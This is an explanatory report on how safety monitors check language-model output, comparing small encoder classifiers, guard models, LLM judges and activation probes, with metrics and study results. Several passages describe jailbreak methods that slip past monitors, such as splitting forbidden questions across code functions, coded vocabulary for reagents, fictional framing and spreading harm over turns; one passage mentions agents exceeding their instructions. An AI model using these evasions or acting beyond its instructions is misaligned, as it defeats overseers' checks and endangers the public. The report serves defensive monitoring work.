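# Small Classifiers, Language-Model Judges and Activation Probes as Monitors of AI Output

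## What an output monitor does and the three ways to build one

Companies that sell access to language models train them to refuse dangerous requests, and commonly also run a second system called a monitor. The monitor checks each exchange (a user's input and the model's response) and flags any that break the company's policy, such as a ban on helping with nerve agents or producing working malware. Engineers also call it a guardrail, a safeguard or a safety classifier.

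Refusal training alone often fails against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give content it is meant to refuse. In early 2025 the AI developer Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks against its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, and 86% of them worked. With monitors on the input and the output, 4.4% worked, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The prompts were fixed, so the drop is weaker evidence of how well monitors stop an attacker who studies them and adjusts.

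A user who gets a refusal may not know which of the two systems produced it. In Anthropic's API, a refusal from either system ends the reply with the same "refusal" code, but a separate field shows which classifier, if any, blocked the request.

### The path of one exchange

A user might ask a chatbot to help troubleshoot an experiment with a respiratory virus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, lists this as dual-use help, meaning it is valuable to both medicine and weapons makers. OpenAI restricts such help for users it has not vetted.

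The first check runs on the input, before the model writes anything. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 models, the classifiers check stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected apps as well as the typed message, so a document the user never wrote can trigger them, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Stopping a request here saves the computation needed to generate an answer, but the harm may not be visible yet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. An input check can mistake that prompt for ordinary code.

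The second check runs while the model writes. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and chat products usually show the tokens as they arrive. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built an "exchange classifier" for this stage. It judges the prompt first, then the growing response a batch of tokens at a time, always together with the prompt. It needs the prompt because attackers had learned to make the model write in a private code, such as calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which a monitor that sees only the output can easily miss. Anthropic's 2025 system had this weakness because it used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Human testers found 13 serious holes in that system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000, about half the rate. The ratio is uncertain with only two holes found, but the improvement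 is believable because the exchange classifier sees the prompt and response together.

A third check can run on the finished response. The monitor then has the whole text, but if the product streams its answers, the user has already read them. Checks at this stage therefore suit products that deliver everything at once. OpenAI's image generator, for example, withholds the finished picture until a monitor has checked it against policy.

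The simplest response to a flag is blocking, but a developer can also reroute the request to another model. When a classifier on Opus 5.5 flags a dual-use virology request, Anthropic reruns it on the less capable Opus 5, which may still answer it. Anthropic tells the user about the switch and keeps the conversation on the weaker model until the user changes it back. On OpenAI's agent products, a flag can pause the task, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that users in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then have to review the action before it continues. In voice conversations, OpenAI can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, or end the call.

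Human reviewers come in later, mostly to look at accounts. When an account crosses a risk threshold in OpenAI's monitoring, the company may send it for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer, who can look for patterns that no single message shows. OpenAI can then restrict or ban the account.

How much harm a monitor's mistake does depends on the response it triggers. A reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to a weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). The downgrade was an irritation, but a system that blocks outright would have left the user with no answer, and one that suspends accounts could have locked a biologist out.

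### Monitors that make the user wait and monitors that do not

An inline monitor holds back the model's output until it has finished checking it, so its running time adds to the user's wait. *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, a practitioner's guide on hamel.dev, allows such checks a few milliseconds and leaves slower judgements to evaluators that run after the response and don't block it.

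Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers both arrangements for streamed text, and its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains the tradeoff. In synchronous mode, the service holds each chunk of the response until it is scanned. In asynchronous mode, it shows chunks immediately and scans them in the background. If the scan finds a problem, the service blocks later chunks, but the user has already seen the earlier ones.

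OpenAI's activation-based monitors let text stream normally until they detect something suspicious. The stream then pauses while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and either resumes or stops for good, so only suspicious exchanges are delayed. For agents, OpenAI runs another monitor alongside the work. It checks the agent's written reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has gone beyond its instructions, and it can halt the session. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor steps in. A late flag on harmful text still lets a company trace the user, but a flag is less useful once an agent has deleted a database.

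Operators can also run a monitor that takes no action on what it detects. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this detect mode and recommends it for finding mistakes before customers do.

### Three kinds of monitor

An encoder classifier is a small model that reads a whole text at once, in both directions, and outputs scores for fixed labels. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained and released one called LeanGuard, which has 395 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It converts the exchange into a single list of numbers, which three small output layers use to predict whether the request was harmful, whether the model complied, and whether the response was harmful. It doesn't explain its scores or take the policy as input. It learns what the policy prohibits from labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing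 gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out about traditional safety classifiers, so a new policy means retraining. Almost anyone can run an encoder, and Na supplies LeanGuard in a format meant to run directly on devices such as robots.

A generative monitor is a language model that reads the exchange along with written instructions and answers in words. Some are guard models, which are fine-tuned (trained further) to give safety verdicts. Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with a 7-billion-parameter model and a dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model receives a numbered list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", it adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. Other generative monitors are LLM judges, which are general language models prompted with a policy and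 asked for a verdict, often with reasons. gpt-oss-safeguard combines features of both. OpenAI fine-tuned it for safety work, but it takes whatever policy a developer writes and returns its reasoning with the conclusion.

Anyone with access to a language model can set up a judge, and the weights of many guard models are free to download, but hardware limits their use. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds on an ordinary processor, so they need a graphics processor to run at a usable speed. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are larger, at 20 and 120 billion parameters.

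An activation probe does not read text at all. As a language model processes each token it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, called activations. A probe is a very small classifier trained on those numbers. Cunningham and colleagues give the simplest form, which in slightly lighter notation is

p = σ(w·a + b)

where a is the list of activations at the current token, w a list of learned weights of the same length, b a learned constant, and σ the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, and the probe can produce a fresh one at every token. It gives no reasons. It costs very little, because the watched model has computed the activations anyway.

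One drawback of probes is that they need access to the watched model's weights, or at least to its activations while it runs. A developer can probe its own models, and anyone can probe an open-weight model on their own machines, but a business that rents a closed model over the internet usually cannot. Probes also do not transfer between models. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because the activation patterns differ.

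A company can combine different kinds of monitor. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses probes and fast topical classifiers to pick out conversations about biology or hacking, then passes them to a language model that reasons about the policy. This arrangement is called a cascade.

### "Discriminative" and "generative"

Papers on monitors often call encoders discriminative and guard models generative, which can mislead readers who know these terms from statistics. In statistics, a discriminative classifier models P(y | x), the probability of a label y given a text x. A generative classifier models the joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how texts and labels occur together, and derives the label using Bayes' rule. The classic spam filter is generative in this sense. It learns how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, then picks the category that better accounts for a new message.

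By that test, all three kinds of monitor are normally discriminative. For a guard that reasons before giving its verdict, Na writes the task as P(r, y | x), where r is the reasoning, y is the verdict and x is the exchange. Because x is to the right of the bar, the guard takes the exchange as given and does not use the probability of x to reach a verdict. When a monitor is called "generative", the word means only that the model produces text.

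Even then, the line between classifiers and generative monitors is blurred. Inan and colleagues note that Llama Guard's score can come straight from the probability of its first output token. Used this way, a 7-billion-parameter text generator works as a classifier and returns only the probability of "unsafe". Mozilla.ai's catalogue, *Guardrails*, includes another monitor that takes its verdict from the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Anthropic's exchange classifier is also a language model, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku, but it operates with a numerical threshold. This report counts all of these as generative monitors because they are built on text-generating models. For someone choosing between products, it probably matters more how much the model writes before its verdict, since that determines the delay and whether there is any explanation to read.

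### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 exchanges that people have already sorted into 100 harmful and 900 harmless.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the monitor, and it falls steeply when harmful exchanges are much rarer than the one in ten assumed here.

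F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a monitor cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is less informative because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 90%, compared with 93.5% for the monitor in this example.

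Most monitors can produce a score, and they flag an exchange when its score is above a threshold. Suppose the operator raises the threshold, and the monitor now flags 60 harmful exchanges and 9 harmless ones. Recall drops to 60%, the false positive rate drops to 1%, and precision rises to 87%, but F1 is still 0.71. Two settings with the same F1 can thus affect users very differently, since one flags 45 harmless exchanges and the other flags 9. Anthropic's researchers chose their threshold to control false positives, setting it so that the exchange classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

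AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is a perfect ranking. A judge that returns only a word gives a single point on this plot, not a curve. AUROC also includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that stops a third of all harmless traffic. Na prefers to fix the false positive rate at a small value and report the recall there, which is closer to the decision an operator faces.

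Recall alone is not enough to judge a monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that its monitoring system had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult test set, but it gives no false positive rate beside these figures, so readers can't tell from them how much harmless work the system stopped. A monitor's scores can also rank exchanges well but be poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't closely match the actual probability of harm.

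Researchers disagree about how encoders, generative monitors and probes compare on accuracy, false alarms and calibration, cost and delay, and resistance to attackers who adapt to the monitor. They also disagree about whether a monitor must be as capable as the system it checks.

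## The case for small encoder classifiers

Supporters of encoder classifiers argue that a monitor needs to read text but not write it, because it only has to choose among a few labels for text that already exists. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) calls safety classification "fundamentally a language understanding task". On this view, a guard model with billions of parameters uses extra compute to support text generation, which the task doesn't require.

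The best general evidence comes from outside safety research. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders (the left-to-right models behind chatbots), ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same size, data and training recipe. They differed only in the direction of attention, explained below, and in the training task, which was filling in hidden words for the encoder and predicting the next word for the decoder. On MNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2 and the 400-million-parameter decoder scored 88.2. The decoders did better on average at tasks that involve producing text.

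These pairs stop at 1 billion parameters, and many LLM judges are far larger. Weller and colleagues note that the top models on leaderboards for comparing and retrieving texts had 7 billion parameters or more, and that no encoders of that size existed to compete with them. Making encoders bigger may not help much. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) points out that in the same suite, each doubling between 17 and 68 million parameters added about four points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, but going from 400 million to 1 billion added only 0.8. Some of that flattening is probably due to the test, since scores had already passed 90. The pairs are good evidence for choosing an encoder over a decoder of similar size, but they don't show how an encoder compares with a decoder a hundred times larger.

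### How an encoder reaches a verdict

Suppose a user asks "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" and the model replies with a command. An encoder splits the exchange into tokens and turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,024 of them in Weller and colleagues' 400-million-parameter model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in that model. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. In simplified form:

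new vector for token i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a transformed copy of token j's vector, and the weight αᵢⱼ sets how much token j influences token i. For each token i, these weights add up to 1.

In an encoder, j runs over the whole text, so the vector for "kill" can use information from "Python process" and shift toward the computing sense of the word. In a decoder, j stops at i, so each vector reflects only the text up to that point, and the one for "kill" misses "Python process". The decoder can still combine the two in the vectors for later tokens, which can use information from "kill".

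After its last layer, the encoder has one vector per token and must reduce these to a single vector for the whole exchange, a step called pooling. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025), a paper from a security vendor, describes several options. The model can average the token vectors, take the vector of a special marker placed at the start of the text, or learn weights that give more influence to the tokens most relevant to an attack.

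A classification head then converts the pooled vector h into probabilities:

p = softmax(W h)

W is a table of learned weights with one row per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and the rest of the encoder to raise the probability of the correct label on each example. LeanGuard's three output layers are heads of this kind, so one forward pass (a trip through the layers) produces all three verdicts.

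A generative monitor also reads the exchange in one pass, but it needs another pass for each token it writes after the first. These passes must run in sequence because each depends on the token before it. A monitor that writes only "unsafe" and a category code needs only a few passes, while one that writes an explanation first may need hundreds.

Some language models, including Llama Guard, can classify text without generating a written answer. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one with 3 billion parameters that takes a plain-language safety question and returns a single score after one pass. Compared with such models, the encoder's remaining advantages are its smaller size and, if Weller and colleagues' result carries over to safety, better text comprehension for that size.

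### Taking the reasoning out of a guard

Some guard models do write long outputs. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to reason step by step before giving a verdict. They made the training data by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o about 127,000 exchanges with the correct labels and having it write reasoning that led to those labels.

Na used the same data to test whether the reasoning improved the verdicts. Na trained Llama-3.2-1B, a 1.24-billion-parameter decoder, once to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and once to write the verdict alone, keeping the examples, optimizer and training schedule the same. Na did the same with T5, an older model with an encoder and a decoder, and trained LeanGuard on the labels only. The scores below are F1, averaged over three tasks (spotting harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals) and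 three training runs.

| Base model | Parameters | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (decoder) | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base (encoder-decoder) | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard (encoder) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

On Llama, the reasoning made no measurable difference. On T5, it lowered the score by seven points, but Na gives that result less weight because when a model generates long text, its early mistakes can cause later ones. LeanGuard has about a third as many parameters as the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, but scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner's 82.05 in Na's tests.

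Na extends the conclusion to 3 billion parameters, but on weaker evidence. That comparison uses the published score of the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, 82.50, without a matching model trained only on verdicts. It also omits the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which scored 84.09 in Liu and colleagues' own tests, about a point above LeanGuard. That lead may be due to the model's larger size rather than its reasoning.

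Liu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning, after training on it raised their 1-billion-parameter model's F1 from 74.71 to 81.01. Na's team got a similar score with reasoning (81.35) but a much higher one without it (81.42). Liu and colleagues' models without reasoning look poorly trained. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 67.48, well below the 1-billion one, and adding more datasets to its training cut its F1 at spotting refusals from 87.65 to 56.57. Na's higher figure is therefore more believable, and it removes most of the apparent benefit of reasoning.

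Na also examined what the written reasoning does by having the guard reason afresh several times about the same input. The majority verdict differed from the original on 5.08% of inputs. Na infers that the guard reaches a verdict before it starts writing, and that the reasoning changes that verdict only about 5% of the time. The test doesn't establish this, because if the reasoning corrected the same initial mistake every time, all the samples would agree and the test would register no change.

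A second measurement fits Na's account better. Na trained a linear probe on the guard's activations when it gave its verdict, then applied the probe to earlier points in the reasoning. The guard's estimated confidence that the input was harmful averaged about 0.67 both early and late. An average can stay flat while individual verdicts change in opposite directions, so the comparison on Llama remains the main evidence.

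Na puts the cost of reasoning at roughly 100 times that of the encoder. This is an estimate from a formula, in which T is the number of tokens the guard writes before its verdict:

cost ratio ≳ (T + 1) × (1.24 billion / 0.395 billion)

With T around 100, the formula gives about 300, which Na reports as two orders of magnitude. But the formula assumes that every written token requires a full pass over the whole input. In practice, decoders reuse stored calculations, so each new token takes far less computation. Liu and colleagues measured 26.6 milliseconds per query for their 1-billion-parameter guard with reasoning and 8.4 milliseconds for a guard of the same size without it, a factor of about three. LeanGuard should save more than that because it is also smaller, but a hundredfold saving looks too high for a well-optimized system.

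### What LeanGuard's result means for large judges

Na tested fine-tuned guards with at most 3 billion parameters, but none of the frontier models that companies can use as judges. The guards also learned to reason from examples that GPT-4o wrote when it already knew the right answer, so they practiced justifying verdicts more than working them out. Developers typically reward frontier reasoning models for reaching correct answers, which may make their reasoning more useful.

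The benchmarks may also be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning. Na found that projecting LeanGuard's vectors onto a single line separated harmful from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.926. If such a simple method can separate most cases, reasoning can add little. Na accepts this as one possible explanation and expects reasoning to help more with policies that combine several rules or need several steps.

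An experiment in *LPG* (2026) supports that expectation. The researchers took exchanges that broke a written policy and deleted the broken rule from the prompt, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a guard fine-tuned for safety, did so in only 36%, which suggests that it often relied on what it had learned about harm in general and ignored the policy in the prompt. LeanGuard can't be tested this way because its input doesn't include a policy.

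Evidence on whether reasoning helps larger judges is older and mixed. Liu and colleagues found that asking the models to reason raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 73.7 to 78.6, but GPT-4's only from 79.6 to 79.9. Both models often declined to judge (37% of the time for GPT-4o), and the researchers counted those refusals as positive verdicts, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. LeanGuard is strong evidence against using a small reasoning guard for ordinary moderation, but much weaker evidence against using a frontier judge on difficult exchanges.

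### Two models called GLiGuard

Some encoders take their labels as input, which makes them more flexible than LeanGuard. They build on GLiNER, a family of models first designed to find names of people, places and other things in text. Two separate safety models from 2026 are called GLiGuard. Fastino Labs made one, which has 0.3 billion parameters. The other is GLiNER Guard, which its makers shorten to GLiGuard.

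*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes the Fastino model, whose input lists the name of each task and its possible labels, with a marker before every label, followed by the exchange. Attention runs in both directions across the whole input, so the vector at each marker reflects both the label and the text. A small network then turns each vector into a score. The model applies softmax to labels that exclude each other, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and scores each harm category separately, since these can overlap. One pass can therefore cover prompt safety, response safety, refusal, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies.

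Simple rules combine these scores into a verdict. In the standard setup, the model flags a text if either the safety task or any harm category indicates harm, so each extra label can catch more harmful texts but also raise more false alarms. Compared with using the safety task alone, this setup raised F1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 95.8 to 99.0, but lowered it on OpenAI's moderation benchmark from 73.0 to 69.0. Adding the jailbreak labels lowered the moderation score further, to 66.9.

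Fastino's model averaged 87.7 F1 on prompts and 82.7 on responses. The best guards in the comparison, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 89.4 and 84.1. Zaratiana and colleagues say they report macro-averaged F1, but their figures for the guard model WildGuard match those that Liu and colleagues list as F1 on the harmful class alone. If the models were scored on different metrics, the gap may not be as small as it looks. Fastino's model also scored well below its average on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. It scored 74.3 there, while WildGuard scored 94.7.

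The errors that Zaratiana and colleagues inspected by hand fit this pattern. The model flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about family gatherings as hate, and it missed a hacking request framed as a cyberpunk novel. Some apparent errors were labeling mistakes in the benchmark, where "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" was labeled safe and a request for Frodo Baggins's driver's license number was labeled unsafe.

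In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) combine safety labelling with the detection of personal data, such as names and addresses. They built three versions with 145 to 209 million parameters. One compact version encodes the labels separately from the text, so an operator with a stable policy can compute the label vectors once and reuse them for every exchange.

The three versions of GLiNER Guard scored between 66 and 72 F1 on prompts in PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark, but only 49 to 59 on responses. YuFeng-XGuard, a generative guard with 8 billion parameters, scored 85.8 on prompts and 79.2 on responses. For a company monitoring its model's output, the response scores matter more, and GLiNER Guard's are too low for it to be used alone.

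### When the policy changes

The most practical objection to encoders is that a new policy requires retraining. If a company decides to allow fictional violence but ban betting tips, someone has to label examples under the new rules and retrain LeanGuard on them.

Training a small encoder takes little compute. Datta and Rajasekar trained one with 395 million parameters in about an hour on a single GPU. Na reached an F1 of 81.43 with a quarter of the training data, compared with 82.90 for all of it. But a quarter is still about 32,000 labelled exchanges, so most of the expense is in labelling. That may not be a problem for a company that changes its policy once a year, but it probably is for one that responds to a new kind of abuse every week.

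Encoders that take labels as input may not avoid the problem. An operator can type in a new label, but the model can accept it without having learned what it means. Minko and colleagues tested their models on Banking77, where a model has to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types it hasn't trained on. The two compact versions got 1% and 8% right, and random guessing would get a little over 1%. The largest version reached 59%, but the general-purpose GLiNER model it started from had scored 70% before the safety training. Zaratiana and colleagues claim only that users can choose among the tasks and labels their model supports, and they leave tests on other policies to future work.

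Language models that take a written policy have trouble here too. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models can apply a policy supplied in the prompt, and even frontier models had difficulty, especially when rules had exceptions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 23.6% when given the whole policy and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. Judging rules separately is close to what a label-reading encoder does, so encoders may be at less of a disadvantage with simple lists of bans than with policies whose rules depend on each other. An operator can still change a language model's policy in minutes, which is an advantage if someone then tests whether the model follows the new policy.

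### Long exchanges and borrowed labels

Some encoders can also handle long texts, despite their reputation for handling only short ones. Most older encoders accept at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, but ModernBERT, the encoder LeanGuard is built on, accepts 8,192, according to *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024). Safety encoders often use much shorter inputs. Na trained LeanGuard on inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, and Minko and colleagues trained theirs on inputs of up to 384.

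Na found that a 512-token input limit was enough to match the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, but attributed this to benchmarks whose texts are short or show the harm early. A long coding session or a document with one dangerous paragraph near the end would be a harder test. Leaving earlier turns out of the input can also cause failures that a longer limit wouldn't fix. Jeon and colleagues' encoder received only the final question and answer, and often missed harm that an attacker had spread over several turns.

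The claim that a monitor needs no ability to write also applies only to the monitor in use, because its training often depends on larger models that do write. GPT-4.1 supplied the harm categories and jailbreak strategies for Fastino's GLiGuard, and Jeon and colleagues took their labels from a majority vote of seven automated judges. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* trains small models to reproduce a large guard's output. CoLaGuard, the guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), first learns from explanations written by expert models, then gradually moves that reasoning into its internal calculations, so that in use it writes only the labels.

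Encoders can tolerate some bad labels. When Na randomly corrupted 30% of LeanGuard's training labels, F1 fell only from 83.04 to 80.56. Na didn't train a reasoning guard on corrupted labels, so the experiment doesn't show which design tolerates them better. Random errors also do less harm than consistent ones, because they partly cancel out. If a larger model labelled the training data and always mistook security research for hacking, the encoder would learn the same mistake, and a test set labelled by that model would score it as correct.

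## The case for language models as judges and guards

Platforms have different rules about what text they allow. A video game forum may want to remove posts about cheating, which most other sites would allow, and a review site may want to catch reviews that look fake. OpenAI uses both examples to argue for monitors that take a written policy as input. Unlike an encoder such as LeanGuard, which learns a policy only from labelled examples, a language model can take the written rules as input, apply them to a case that no example covers, and output reasons for its decision.

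The rest of the conversation matters too. Inan and colleagues illustrate Llama Guard with a user who asks a harmless question, how to buy a tiger in America, and a chatbot whose reply encourages theft: "Go to the zoo, steal one."

Real conversations can also be very long. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an average of about 19,300 input tokens across 1,000 exchanges sampled from Claude.ai, more than twice what ModernBERT accepts. A few huge documents may account for much of that average, but a monitor has to handle those as well. Not every language model can take inputs that long, though. Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

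### How Llama Guard applies a list of rules

Llama Guard's prompt has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of hazard categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. In the tiger example, the guard writes "safe" when told to judge the user, but "unsafe" and then "O3", the code for criminal planning, when told to judge the chatbot.

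A guard always trained on the same list of categories could learn to ignore the list. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues removed random categories from some training prompts. In others, they removed the category that the exchange violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering so that the model could not memorize that O3 meant criminal planning.

They then tested the guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which follows a different policy. They measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Replacing the guard's own categories in the prompt with OpenAI's raised the score only from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation service. This was not a demanding test of whether the guard follows the list in its prompt, because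 the two policies overlap and the guard was scored only on whether a text was harmful under any category.

Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes a later version of Llama Guard with 14 categories and eight languages. On Meta's internal English test of responses, the model had an F1 of 0.939 and flagged 4.0% of harmless responses. GPT-4, prompted with the same categories, had an F1 of 0.805 and flagged 15.2%. Meta warns that a guard tends to do better on tests that match its policy, as this one did. Meta also notes that some verdicts on defamation, intellectual property and elections need current facts. A monitor that reads only the exchange may have no way to tell whether an accusation against a politician is true.

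### Reading a score from a word

Before a language model writes its first token, it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

P("unsafe") = exp(z_unsafe) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Meta uses the result as Llama Guard 3's score and compares it with a threshold.

Suppose a guard gives one exchange a 0.45 probability of being unsafe and another 0.001. If it writes the more likely verdict, it labels both "safe", and the verdicts alone don't distinguish them. An operator who keeps the probabilities can set the threshold at 0.3 and flag the first exchange, or send the highest-scoring exchanges to human reviewers. Mozilla.ai's software for running Llama Guard 3 keeps only the verdict, since it searches the output for the word "unsafe" and leaves the score field empty. Missing probabilities also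 limit research. Neither Inan and colleagues nor Meta could compute an AUPRC for GPT-4, because they had no probabilities from it.

The score also covers all the categories together. To get a score for each category, Inan and colleagues ran the guard once per category, with only that category in the prompt. Llama Guard 3's list has 14 categories, so this would take 14 runs, while an encoder with 14 output scores needs one.

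Judges that reason first raise a further problem. By the time such a judge reaches its verdict, it has usually argued for one side, so the probability of the verdict token mostly reflects that argument. The probability for the exchange x as a whole is an average over every line of reasoning r that the judge might have written:

P(unsafe | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(unsafe | x, r)

An operator can estimate this by averaging the judge's results over several runs, but ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one.

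### A policy written the same day

An LLM judge can apply a new policy without being trained on it. Sharma and colleagues wrote a policy for chemical weapons that fits on a page. The judge should flag any conversation that could help someone cause widespread chemical harm, or in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher. It should also flag text it can't understand, but not an ordinary cake recipe. The prompt ends partway through the judge's own answer, after the words "The dialog was", so the judge's next words give the verdict.

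Changing the policy means editing that page, which takes less time than retraining a classifier. When OpenAI releases a model, it often starts with a strict policy and edits it as it learns about the risks in real use.

However, general models are not especially good at applying someone else's rules. OpenAI trained its internal monitor, Safety Reasoner, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching experts' judgments under a given policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are an open implementation of the same approach. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gave each model several policies at once and credited it only if it was right about all of them.

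| Model | Right on every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% |

The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. A monitor that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. The safety training raised the larger open model's score by about 14 points, while using a model with six times as many parameters added less than three points. Teaching a model to apply policies therefore seems to matter more than making it bigger, at least at these sizes.

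OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning from the policy, and it suggests training one for "more complex risks". In its announcement of the models, OpenAI recommends them for nuanced subjects that smaller classifiers handle badly, which seems to conflict with this advice unless the choice depends mainly on how many labels a company has. A company with tens of thousands of good labels should probably train a classifier, but one facing a new kind of abuse won't have them yet. OpenAI gives no figures for the comparison and doesn't identify the classifiers, which could be fine-tuned language models, so the report is weak evidence for encoders in particular.

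Other developers have trained guards to work with changing policies. *GSPR* (2025) describes a guard trained on prompts in which the policy varies, with rewards for naming the right category. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, found that guards that reason beat guards that don't by 3–4% on tests with custom policies. They also trained a guard whose reasoning can be switched off. Without reasoning, it did worse on custom policies but still beat a guard trained without reasoning. They suggest leaving reasoning off while the policy stays the same and turning it on for a new one. This fits Na's finding with LeanGuard that written reasoning didn't help with ordinary moderation.

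### A policy turned into training data

A written policy can also guide a monitor's training, so the monitor doesn't need the policy as input when it runs. Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers this way, starting from a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In Anthropic's example, the constitution allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

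A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The team translated and paraphrased the remaining texts, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They then added ordinary harmless requests and fine-tuned language models on the whole collection.

The classifier for outputs had to judge unfinished text, since Claude shows its answers as it writes them. For a response of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), its training minimized

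L = λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where t runs from 1 to T. Here pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, that the complete response will be harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. As training went on, the team gradually replaced pₜ with the highest estimate so far, because a system that has stopped a response can't take the decision back.

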